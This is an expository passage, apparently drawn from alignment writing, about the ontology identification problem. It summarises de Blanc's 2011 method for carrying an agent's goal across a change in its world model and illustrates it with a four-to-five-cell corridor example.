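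A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and keep pursuing its goal. *Ontology identification problem* gives no general rule for making this change, and notes that the change can raise new questions of value. Some carbon atoms have two more neutrons than usual but form the same bonds, and the original goal doesn't settle whether they count. People face a similar question about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that make us value persons.

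A commenter on Arbital objects that the example is misleading because nobody would give a real machine its goals by writing down a model of the world and pointing to the diamonds in it. The commenter argues that the machine would learn what "diamond" means from experience, and could relearn it the same way when its understanding of physics changed. This is a good objection to the imagined design, since people who learn about quarks still recognise diamonds. But it does not help with the unusual nuclei, because the examples a learner saw may fit either answer, as Quine's linguist found with "gavagai".

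de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, offers a procedure for simple cases. An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old. If U gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state s is then U(φ(s)), or an average if φ spreads s over several old states. To choose φ, a computer searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, with which each model imitates the other as closely as possible. The models should agree about what each action leads to and what the agent will see.

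In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. The best map the program found in ten runs matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, matches the new second and fourth cells with the old second and third, and divides the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect.

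De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the structure of the two models is enough to translate a value from one to the other. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would make the new middle cell worth about half as much as the second. The designers might have wanted the agent next to the left-hand wall or just left of the centre. With four cells, both descriptions meant the same cell, so the designers hadn't needed to specify which they meant.
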